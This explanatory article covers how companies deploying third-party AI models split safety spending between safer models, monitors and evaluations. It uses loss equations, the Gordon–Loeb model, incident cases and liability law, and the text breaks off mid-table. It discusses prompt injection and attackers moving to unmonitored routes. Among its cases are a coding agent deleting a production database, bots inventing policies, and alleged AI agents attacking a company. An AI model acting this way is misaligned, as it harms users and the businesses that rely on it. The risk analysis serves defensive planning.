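# How companies that deploy third-party AI models divide a safety budget between model choice, monitoring and evaluation

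## What does a company building on another firm's model have to decide?

Most companies that put AI into their products use a model trained by another firm. They pay for access to one from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download one that its maker has released, and build something around it, such as a help desk, a coding tool or a program that drafts reports. The company that builds another firm's model into its own product or operations is the deployer, and the firm that trains the model and sells or releases it is the model provider. A deployer cannot retrain the original model, so it mostly has to accept the model's faults. It still has to decide how much to spend on preventing its product from doing harm, and what to spend it on.

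The EU AI Act defines "deployer" and "provider" a little differently. Under *Article 3*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private use. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service under their own name. A shop that commissions a chatbot built on a rented model and launches it under its own brand may therefore be the chatbot's legal provider, even though it did not train the model. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify how much control over an outside contractor makes the customer a provider. For budgeting, the legal label matters less than what each company can change. In that practical sense, the shop is a deployer even if the Act classifies it as a provider.

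### What the deployer controls

Suppose a customer chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection, in which it reads hidden instructions meant to make it act against its operator's wishes. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, divides responsibility for such a leak by layer. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the base model is to injected instructions and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping the damage from spreading through its infrastructure. The application developer is responsible for input checks, guardrails and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The organisation running the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot can access, and having an incident plan. A retailer that builds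 and runs its own chatbot has both the developer's and the operator's responsibilities.

The customer's share of this work depends on what it buys. Microsoft describes a scale from finished software, through managed platforms, to rented infrastructure, with tasks divided differently at each stage. It advises companies to start with finished software because that leaves them the least to design and secure. The buyer of a finished assistant may have no say over the model inside it. A customer on a managed platform cannot repair the model but can pick a different one, and CoSAI makes that customer responsible for evaluating models, choosing a vendor, and designing the application with its safety systems.

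What an AI agent is permitted to do matters as much as which model it uses. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, advises organisations to decide early whether a task suits an agent, which tools the agent gets, whether it can change data or only read it, and which actions need a person's approval. It recommends hard limits over written instructions, because an agent might misuse a tool it has been told to leave alone but cannot misuse one it has no access to.

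In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which makes automation software, scored its internal IT tickets on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for costing AI deployments, makes a similar distinction in customer support, where an assistant may draft the explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check.

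The deployer also chooses what to test and what to monitor. IMDA recommends testing whole workflows before launch, and repeating the tests because an agent can behave differently on the same input. It then recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. Testing and monitoring both cost money that could otherwise pay for a better model.

### Three uses of the money

A hazard is a request or situation in which the AI system could cause harm, either by accident or because someone intends it. Most conversations with a customer-service agent contain none. The failure rate, p, is the share of hazards in which the model does the harmful thing. A company can lower p by paying for a safer model, which might be a more expensive one from the same provider or one from a competitor.

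A monitor is software, or a person, that checks inputs, outputs or actions during use and can stop or flag them. It leaves the model unchanged but changes the catch rate, c, which is the share of the model's failures that the monitor stops before harm is done. If a customer's data leaks at night and a reviewer reads the flag the next morning, the flag may help with the clean-up but doesn't increase c.

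An evaluation tests the system, before launch or at intervals, to estimate how often and in what ways it fails. Testing alone changes neither p nor c, so a company that tests its agent and then changes nothing has spent money without reducing its expected loss. The test is worth its cost only if it changes a decision, such as which model to buy, where to put a monitor or whether to launch. Providers also run tests, but not on the retailer's prompts, tools and customer records. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a way for application developers to test their own products. It presents these tests as a complement to the provider's evaluations and warns that they could shift the burden away from the provider.

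Models and monitors can partly substitute for each other. Abbas and colleagues write the expected cost of a request as the price of the first answer, plus the expected cost of retries and human review, plus the probability of each kind of failure times the damage it does. By this formula, a more expensive model can cost less overall if it prevents enough retries, reviews and failures, and a cheap model with a good checker can cost less than an expensive model whose answers go unchecked. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it shows that either can happen but not how often.

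### The loss equation

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the US standards agency NIST uses much the same definition. For a deployer it helps to split the probability into the parts that different purchases change:

loss = h × p × (1 − c) × H

h is the number of hazards in a year, p is the failure rate, 1 − c is the share of failures the monitor misses, and H is the harm per failure in dollars. Their product is the expected loss for a year, averaged over good and bad years.

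Safety engineers in the chemical industry have done this kind of calculation for decades. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes a fuel depot that fills its tanks 50 times a year. Staff connect the wrong tank about once in 200 attempts, or 0.25 times a year, so a tank could overflow once every four years if nothing else prevents it. An alarm that fails one time in ten reduces this to once every forty years.

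The arithmetic is easy, but accurate numbers for the terms are harder to get. The term p is the easiest to misread because a published safety score looks so much like it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate. They propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are in real use, since a model does little damage by failing on requests nobody makes. That product corresponds to h × p in the equation, counted per request. Severity still has to be accounted for separately, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm.

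A company also has to define "failure" before it compares two models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts repeatedly, collecting 9,000 responses per model, and multiplied the observed failure rate by an expected number of queries. By this method, models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. But the ratios between models changed with the definition of failure, because the broader definitions also counted outputs such as gibberish.

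The catch rate, c, is specific to a pairing of model and monitor, so a monitor that stops 80% of one model's failures may stop more or fewer of another's. H is the average harm of only the failures that get through. If a monitor stops minor failures but misses serious ones, H rises, and a deployer who keeps using the old figure will underestimate its risk.

Some harms cannot be given a dollar figure. Abbas and colleagues leave these harms, such as severe clinical errors and disclosures of sensitive personal data, out of the sum and put a ceiling on their probability instead. They also ask whose harm the figure covers. A company that counts only its own refunds, fines and legal costs will get a smaller H than one that counts the damage to everyone the failure affects.

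### A retailer's customer-service agent

Imagine a retailer whose agent, built on a rented model, handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. One conversation in a thousand is a hazard, so h = 1,000: someone asks for a delivery address that belongs to another customer, say, or the agent is about to send an order history to the wrong person. The model fails in 10% of these. There is no monitor, so c = 0, and each failure costs $10,000. That makes 100 failures a year and an expected loss of

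1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0) × $10,000 = $1,000,000.

The retailer has two offers on the table. All the figures are invented for illustration, with easy arithmetic in mind.

| | Today | With the safer model | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, p | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Catch rate, c | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Extra cost per year | none | $200,000 | $250,000 |

It could also take both offers or neither, or pay for an evaluation first.

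Economists would look at marginal spending, judging the next dollar by how much expected loss it removes. At the retailer's current rates, cutting the failure rate by one percentage point prevents ten failures a year and removes $100,000 of expected loss. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point stops one failure, worth $10,000. These figures alone don't rank the offers, because a point off the failure rate and a point on the catch rate have different prices. The retailer also can't buy a tenth of a new model, so in practice "the next dollar" means the next purchase. By the same test, the budget is large enough once no further purchase would remove more loss than it costs.

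### Accidents, attackers and routes

So far h, p and c have been fixed numbers, which is reasonable for accidents. Customers mistype order numbers at about the same rate whatever the retailer spends on protection. But fixed numbers don't suit an adaptive attacker, who looks for the least protected route and moves to it.

An attack and an accident can cause harm that looks identical. IMDA notes that an agent may leak data because an attacker exploited it or because it failed to recognise the data as sensitive. But an attacker can try again. Suppose every attempt fools the model and the monitor stops four in five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 89%. Attackers also learn from blocked attempts, so a catch rate measured on accidents may not hold against them.

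Some deployers already treat the two groups differently. When Stability Solutions, another company in the IMDA case studies, opened an agent to outsiders, it added protections that its internal agents did not have. Its employees also vet outsiders' messages before they reach the agent. A retailer with a million conversations a year could hardly vet messages this way.

Where each protection sits also matters. The retailer's model and its proposed monitor would both guard the chat window, and harm gets through only if both fail. That is why p and 1 − c multiply; teaching slides from Purdue University present the rule for industrial plants as a logical AND. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It works less well when the layers share a weakness. In the fuel depot that Chambers describes, the high-level alarm relies on the same gauge that staff use to control the filling, so if the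 gauge fails, the alarm does too. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent could have a similar problem.

Now suppose the agent also reads documents that customers upload with their returns, and the monitor checks only the chat. The documents are a second route, with their own hazards and their own failure rate, and the losses from the two routes add:

loss = h₁ × p₁ × (1 − c₁) × H₁ + h₂ × p₂ × (1 − c₂) × H₂

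A better chat monitor shrinks only the first term. Chambers warns against a related shortcut in chemical plants, where some analysts size a safety system for only the most demanding cause of an accident. This underestimates the protection they need, because the other causes add to the total. For accidents, the deployer can estimate the two terms separately, but an adaptive attacker links them. As the chat gets harder to abuse, attempts move to the uploaded documents, so spending on c₁ raises h₂. Weakest-link models, in which overall safety equals the safety of the least protected part, describe the extreme case.

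## Which losses fall on the deployer, and how large are they?

The retailer's $10,000 per failure is an average over several kinds of cost. If its agent sends one customer's order history to another, the retailer pays staff to investigate and repair the system. If it switches the agent off in the meantime, it loses sales or has to have staff answer the chats. It may owe the customer compensation and a regulator a fine. Some customers will shop elsewhere. Other failures cost money directly, such as when an agent refunds an order that nobody returned.

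In *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*, Farrow sorts cyber losses by whether they reduce a company's profit through lower prices, lower sales or higher production costs. A deployer that adds a fall in its share price to these losses counts the same damage twice, because the fall reflects the profits that investors expect the company to lose.

### Five failures and who paid for them

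In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a fault in an outside firm's model. The C$812 also excludes the staff time that the airline spent on months of emails and on defending the claim.

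Deloitte's Australian firm lost more in 2025. Its report for a government department, written under a contract worth about A$440,000, contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research that does not exist. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000. It did so even though the department itself had licensed the model used in the drafting, OpenAI's GPT-4o, through Microsoft's cloud, according to People Matters.

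In February 2026 Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost $1.78 million after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote faulty code for the component that supplies Moonwell with prices. The code priced one currency far below its actual value, which set off forced sales of customers' holdings, and users bore part of the damage. The $1.78 million figure comes from OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

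In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running the same model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Neither PocketOS nor its customers have put a sum on the disruption. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data from its separate disaster backups within half an hour of speaking to PocketOS's founder. Without those backups, PocketOS would have lost three months of reservations. Reducing H with a backup can cost less than reducing p with a better model, though a backup doesn't change the failure rate or the catch rate.

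The loss from departing customers is the hardest to estimate. In April 2025, Cursor's support bot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and the false rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before a co-founder corrected it, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. Nobody has published how many subscribers Cursor lost over the incident.

### What the surveys measure

News stories are a poor sample of ordinary failures. The main alternative is the annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute compiles it, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsors and analyses it. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. Breaches of AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure made up 21% of the breaches, up from 13% a year earlier, according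 to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss at $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. IBM's headline figure of $6 million is for breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malware, rather than for attacks on AI systems.

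A deployer should be careful about using these numbers as its H. One breach may expose thousands of records, while the retailer's typical failure exposes one. About 126 companies in the sample had an AI-related breach, so the average for any single type of attack is based on even fewer. Every company in the sample had a breach of some kind, so the report can't show how often breaches happen. The companies' own representatives estimated the costs. The average in the 2025 edition left out breaches of more than a million records, according to the summary site databreachcost.pages.dev (2026).

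In the report, breaches that took more than 200 days to find and contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for those that took less time. A monitor that flags a leak too late to stop it may therefore still reduce H, although some of the difference is probably because large breaches take longer to contain.

The consultancy EY reports losses of a similar size but includes different kinds of loss. EY (2025) surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries, and 99% reported losses from AI-related risks, averaging $4.4 million per company. EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* gives a newer average of $4.9 million, and its examples of losses include pilot projects that never grew and work redone because of poor training data. These losses come from disappointing projects as well as harmful failures, and the averages are per company, so they can't be used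 to work out the cost per failure.

### How contracts and courts divide the loss

A customer harmed by the retailer's agent will usually sue the retailer, since the customer has no contract with the model provider. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts, at least at first, to place the risk on the company using the technology, though they think cases will be more complicated where one company develops a tool and others use it along a supply chain. The retailer may then try to recover its loss from the provider, but providers' terms almost always disclaim warranties and limit liability, according to the insurance guide insureyouragent-com.pages.dev. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found a standard liability cap of twelve months' fees.

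If the retailer pays its provider $300,000 a year, it can recover at most that amount, less than a third of its expected annual loss of $1,000,000. Some providers add an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims against the customer. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023 that they would defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but those promises don't cover losses from a leaked order history.

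Courts may yet move more of the loss to providers. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai discusses four recent cases from China, Germany and the United States and concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for false output.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will also change the division. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A deployer can also be liable as a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer like Moffatt would still need another legal route.

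### Insurance

A deployer can pay an insurer to take some of the remaining risk, but its existing policies may not cover AI. Around October 2025, insurers began adding AI exclusions to business policies at renewal. They have also started to sell separate cover for AI. Lloyd's of London launched policies through the start-up Armilla in May 2025. According to PYMNTS, these pay for court claims by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, followed in March 2026 with a policy for small and mid-sized businesses.

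Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a premium, and an insured company has less reason to prevent failures unless its premium depends on its precautions. Insurers rely on their customers' losses happening at different times, but many deployers use the same few models, so one fault in a shared model could produce claims from all the companies using it at once. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) calls this accumulation risk.

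### Spending that the law requires

The law requires some monitoring and testing, regardless of how much it benefits the deployer. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the main dates in the EU's AI Act. The table gives the current dates, which the law firms Cooley and Orrick have summarised.

| Duty | Who has it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
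| Have reasonable safeguards against sexual images of real people without consent, and against child abuse material | Providers whose systems could foreseeably generate them | 2 December 2026 |
| Monitor the system, have competent people oversee it, keep its logs | Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Test the system before sale and monitor it afterwards | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
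| The same high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Deployers and providers | 2 August 2028 |

A company that launches a high-risk system built on a third-party model under its own brand has the provider's duties and must pay for testing as well as monitoring. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a guide for operators, most violations by deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

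The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Replacing the system's model might count as a substantial modification. If it does, a deployer that buys a safer model in 2028 would also have to pay for compliance, and could decide to keep the old model to avoid that expense.

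The retailer's customer-service agent is not a high-risk system, so the AI Act requires little more than telling customers that they are talking to a machine. But the agent handles personal data, so the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires security suited to the risk, including regular testing where appropriate. Other industries have their own rules. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has warned them to develop procedures for false AI output and to look closely at agents that might exceed their authority.

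A safety budget should start from compulsory spending. A bank that must monitor its credit-scoring system can choose only whether to exceed the required minimum, and it should judge the extra spending only by the further loss it prevents. The minimum may be low, since the AI Act requires deployers to monitor but doesn't set the share of problems they must catch.

### Harm that others pay for

Much of the harm from a failure may fall on people other than the deployer. When a retailer leaks personal data, customers spend hours restoring their identities and banks pay to reissue cards. If Moffatt had not pursued a claim for months, he would have lost the whole C$650. OECD's *AI System Failures Cause Major Losses for Starbucks and Pizza Hut* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which a Pizza Hut franchisee with 111 restaurants alleges that it lost over $100 million because of a kitchen-management system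 the chain introduced. Model providers can also cause losses that others bear. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California is suing OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and observes that the hacked company pays for the cleanup after such a break-in.

Losses that fall on others can change what a company buys. Suppose each of the retailer's failures does $10,000 of harm, but only $3,000 of it falls on the retailer. The safer model would prevent 60 failures a year, which saves the retailer $180,000, less than the model's extra cost of $200,000. The monitor would stop 80, saving the retailer $240,000 for $250,000. A retailer that counts only its own losses would buy neither. Counting everyone's losses, the model would save $600,000 and the monitor $800,000, each at least three times its cost.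 Any spending limit based on the company's own loss, such as the 37% rule in security economics, is too low for the same reason.

Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, finds that even making a company pay for all the damage would not lead it to spend the right amounts on security. In Lam's model, a software vendor can spend money on preventing attacks or on damage control, which means finding and fixing bugs after release. Once the vendor discloses a bug, expert customers can protect themselves at their own expense. Their precautions reduce the damages the vendor owes, but the vendor ignores what they spend, so it puts too much into damage control and too little into prevention. Lam shows that a legal minimum standard combined with partial liability can correct both errors.

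A deployer in the same position would favour incident response over a safer model. The result may not fully apply to deployers, because Lam assumes that courts can observe every investment and leaves out attackers who choose their targets strategically.

### Rare, very large losses

An average is a good estimate of annual loss when failures are frequent, small and independent. The retailer expects 100 failures a year, and if they are independent, the number would usually fall between 80 and 120, so its annual loss would stay near $1,000,000. But failures that come from the same model can happen together. If the provider releases an update that raises the failure rate from 10% to 50%, the retailer has 500 failures a year and loses $5,000,000.

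The agent could also expose the entire customer database, at a cost of $100 million. This adds $100,000 to the expected annual loss if the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, $500,000 if it is 1 in 200, and $2 million if it is 1 in 50. Ten years without such a leak would barely help the retailer narrow this twentyfold range, because the chance of that happening is about 99% at the lowest rate, 95% at the middle one and 82% at the highest.

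A loss can also exceed what the company is worth. If the retailer is worth $20 million, a $100 million loss would bankrupt it, and its customers and creditors would bear the other $80 million. At a probability of 1 in 200, the retailer's own expected loss is therefore $100,000 instead of $500,000. However, owners who fear losing the business may spend more than the expected loss to avoid it. Farrow suggests that a company should account for this risk aversion when losses are large enough to amount to a serious gamble, which leads naturally to insurance.

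For losses this large, setting a maximum acceptable probability may be more useful than calculating an average loss. Abbas and colleagues use this kind of limit for harms without a price. The retailer can also limit the damage without knowing the probability. For example, an agent that can open only the current customer's record cannot leak the whole database in one failure.

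## How much is worth spending in total?

Without any protection, the retailer expects to lose $1,000,000 a year to its agent's failures. It should spend much less than that on preventing them, because the first safeguards remove most of the loss and later ones remove less and less. The usual method for deciding how much to spend comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), who studied how much a company should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*.

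### The Gordon–Loeb model

Vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on protection. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The company chooses z, its extra spending on protection. The breach probability function, S(z, v), gives the probability that an attack succeeds once the company has spent z.

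For the retailer, v is the share of hazards that end in harm, now 10%. L is what it would lose if all 1,000 hazards ended in harm, which is 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million. Gordon and Loeb considered a single threat rather than 1,000 hazards, but the retailer's expected loss is still v × L = $1 million.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about the curve:

- A1: S(z, 0) = 0. A system that cannot fail stays that way, whatever the company spends.
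- A2: S(0, v) = v. If the company spends nothing, the vulnerability stays where it was.
- A3: Every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the company likes, though never all the way. The curve is also smooth, with no jumps or corners.

The net benefit of spending z is the loss it removes minus its cost:

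(v − S(z, v))L − z

This is largest where

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1

Here S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending, and z* is the best amount to spend. The left side is the reduction in expected loss from the next dollar spent. The company should keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar. If the first dollar reduces it by less than that, the company should spend nothing.

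### The retailer's best budget

To get numbers out of the model, Gordon and Loeb need a specific curve, and they work with two families. The first is

S = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose β = 1 and α = 1/100,000. The first $100,000 then halves the retailer's expected loss, and $200,000 cuts it to a third. After spending z, the retailer still expects to lose vL/(αz + 1), and the next dollar removes αvL/(αz + 1)² of that. Setting this equal to one dollar gives

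(αz + 1)² = αvL = 10

so αz + 1 is about 3.16 and the best spend is about $216,000.

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus loss | Loss removed by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $2.50 |
| $216,000 | $316,000 | $532,000 | $1.00 |
| $368,000 | $214,000 | $582,000 | $0.46 |
| $500,000 | $167,000 | $667,000 | $0.28 |

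At the best budget, the retailer has about 32 failures a year instead of 100, and preventing more would cost more than it saves. The retailer doesn't need to hit that budget exactly, because any budget between $150,000 and $300,000 leaves it at most $18,000 a year worse off.

The best total spend depends heavily on whose losses count. If the retailer bears only $3,000 of each $10,000 failure, its own L is $3 million and its best spend drops to $73,000. The expected harm to everyone combined would then be $577,000 a year.

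### Where the 37% limit comes from

The second family of curves is

S = v^(αz + 1)

With the same α, each $100,000 cuts the retailer's failure probability to a tenth of its previous value, from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both families the best spend is always below vL/e, where e is about 2.718. This limit is about 37% of the expected loss, or $368,000 for the retailer. The best spend is often far below it. For the first family with β = 1, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, and the retailer's best spend of $216,000 is just under 22%.

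The proof by Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, explains where the number comes from. Call the expected loss that remains at the best budget r. At that point the next dollar removes one dollar, which is a fraction 1/r of what remains. Now suppose that money never becomes more effective in percentage terms as spending rises. Then every earlier dollar removed at least the same fraction of the loss remaining at the time, and the original loss must have been at least r × e^(z*/r). Rearranging gives

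z*/(vL) ≤ (z*/r) × e^(−z*/r)

The right side has the form x × e^(−x), which has a maximum of 1/e at x = 1. At that maximum, a company spends 37% of its original expected loss on protection and still expects to lose another 37%.

Mathematicians call a curve with this percentage property log-convex. Lelarge proved the limit for all such curves, which include both of the original families. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that Baryshnikov proved it independently.

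### Why the most vulnerable system may not come first

The best amount to spend rises with vulnerability on the first family of curves, but rises and then falls on the second. If three systems on the second family each have a potential loss of $1 million and α = 1/100,000, spending $100,000 on each squares its probability of a breach.

| Vulnerability before | Vulnerability after | Expected loss removed |
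|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | $47,500 |
| 50% | 25% | $250,000 |
| 95% | 90.25% | $47,500 |

The $100,000 is worth spending only on the middle system, because the first was already fairly safe and the third is still almost certain to fail. In Gordon and Loeb's own example, with the same α and a potential loss of $400,000, any spending is worthwhile only if vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%.

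They illustrate the third case with a company trying to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret. So many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost too much for the little secrecy it would add. A deployer could face a similar problem if its agent obeys almost any hidden instruction and a filter that blocks one wording leaves many others that work.

Lelarge's general condition for spending to rise with vulnerability is that an extra dollar must reduce the probability of a breach at least as much in a more vulnerable system as in a less vulnerable one. A high failure rate is therefore a reason to look for a remedy, but the deployer still has to estimate how much the remedy would lower that rate.

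### Curves that break the limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was the limit for every curve that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it is not, using the curve

S = v(1 − z/b)^k

which reaches zero when spending reaches b, the price of perfect safety. Suppose perfect safety would cost the retailer $1 million and k is just above 2. Its best spend is then close to $500,000, half its expected loss, and it still expects to lose about $250,000. Assumption A3 rules out perfect safety, but Willemson shows how to reshape the far end of the curve so that it satisfies A3 without changing the best spend.

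A3 also requires the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, to change without jumps. Willemson sees no economic reason for this requirement. Without it, k can fall towards 1 and the best spend can approach 100% of the expected loss. For example, if k = 1.1 and perfect safety costs $865,000, the retailer should spend $787,000 to reduce its expected loss to $71,000.

On these curves, each additional dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining loss than the one before, so the curves are not log-convex. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the Gordon–Loeb model, acknowledges that the 37% rule can fail in such cases and cites Willemson's examples.

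The shape of a deployer's curve depends on how its protections interact. In Lelarge's model, a company chooses from a list of independent protections, each of which multiplies the probability of a breach by some fraction. If the company can buy any share of a protection and starts with the best value for money, the resulting curve is log-convex. The limit should still hold when protections partly duplicate each other, since the duplication makes later purchases less effective. It can fail when protections work only in combination. For example, a monitor that flags suspicious refunds prevents nothing until the retailer also pays someone to act on the flags, so the first part of the spending has no effect and the second part has a large one.

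Purchases that can't be divided cause a similar problem. Gordon and Loeb defend their smooth curve by arguing that companies can often split a large expense into smaller ones, but a deployer cannot replace only part of its model. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) makes the same objection about new security technology in general, which can lower the probability of a breach abruptly.

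Fixed costs have the same effect. Suppose the retailer has to spend $300,000 rebuilding its agent before it can add any safeguards, and the rebuild doesn't reduce risk. Its best total spend is then $516,000, or 52% of its expected loss, and it is still $168,000 better off than if it did nothing. The 37% rule is a reasonable check on spending that a company can raise gradually, such as hours of human review. For a single large purchase, the company should compare the price with the loss it would prevent.

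### Attackers who respond, and attacks that come in bursts

Gordon and Loeb also assume that protection doesn't change how often anyone attacks. Ebel and Mitra drop this assumption. In their model, the defender spends first, knowing how the attacker will respond, and the attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, paying for each one. The defender's best level of spending is generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure, and it can jump after a small change in the initial vulnerability.

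Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, reaches a similar result for attackers who use AI. The attacker's investment makes its attacks stronger and also helps it evade existing defences. The more a company has spent on defence, the more the attacker gains by evading it, and each dollar of defence becomes less effective. This raises the best amount to spend in Bono's model, because the return on defence falls more slowly as spending grows.

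However, the extra spending may not benefit everyone. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that some of it only diverts attackers to other companies, and that companies invest too little in sharing information about attacks. A company spends too little on protection if it ignores its customers' losses, but it may spend too much if it is paying to divert attackers to other companies.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards. It simulates an organisation that faces about 60 attacks a year and loses an average of $10,000 per breach. The expected loss is about $395,000 a year with no new spending and $142,000 with the best policy, which increases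 spending after each attack.

That policy yields up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. Most of the gain comes from spending more early in the year rather than from reacting to bursts. A fixed schedule that ignores bursts but assumes the right average number of attacks comes within 0.6% of the best policy. A schedule that underestimates the average, assuming 27 attacks a year instead of about 61, falls 8% to 11% short of the best policy if the organisation starts without protection.

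Callegaro and colleagues calculated these percentages using settings they chose rather than measured. They also assumed that breaches during a burst cost no more than others. They considered only average losses, so a company that a bad month could bankrupt has more reason to worry about bursts.

### What a deployer has to estimate

To use the model, a deployer needs the current failure rate after any existing monitor (v), the size of the losses (L) and the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding either the probabilities or the potential loss. The curve is harder still to estimate, because it describes what would happen at levels of spending the company has never tried. Willemson points out that there is no evidence that either of the original families of curves matches a real case.

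The retailer could estimate α from its two offers, using the first family of curves with β = 1. The safer model costs $200,000 and leaves an expected loss of $400,000, which gives an α of about 1/133,000. The monitor costs $250,000 and leaves an expected loss of $200,000, which gives an α of 1/62,500. The best budget is about $232,000 with the first value and $188,000 with the second.

Those budgets are close, and the best budget stays between $174,000 and $250,000 as α falls from 1/50,000 to 1/400,000, an eightfold drop in what money buys. The remaining loss varies much more, from $224,000 at the first value to $632,000 at the second. The retailer can therefore set a sensible budget from a rough guess about the curve, but it can't use that guess to predict its remaining loss. If protection is so expensive that α is 1/1,000,000 or less, the retailer should spend nothing.

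The best spend and the remaining loss also depend on the choice of family. With α = 1/100,000, the first family gives a best spend of $216,000 and a remaining loss of $316,000, while the second gives a best spend of $136,000 and a remaining loss of $43,000.

Even a well-estimated curve only relates total spending to total safety. It assumes the company spends each dollar in the best way, so the retailer cannot use it to choose between the model and the monitor. The curve suits evaluation least, because test results help a company indirectly. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes the Gordon–Loeb model as a tool for judging independent technical controls, and uses a different method to value information about attackers, which also helps indirectly.

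### Choosing how widely to deploy

So far the retailer has chosen only how much to spend on protecting its agent. It could also use the agent for fewer things. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends the Gordon–Loeb approach to a company that jointly chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The letter α has a new meaning here.

| Symbol | Meaning in Choi's model |
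|---|---|
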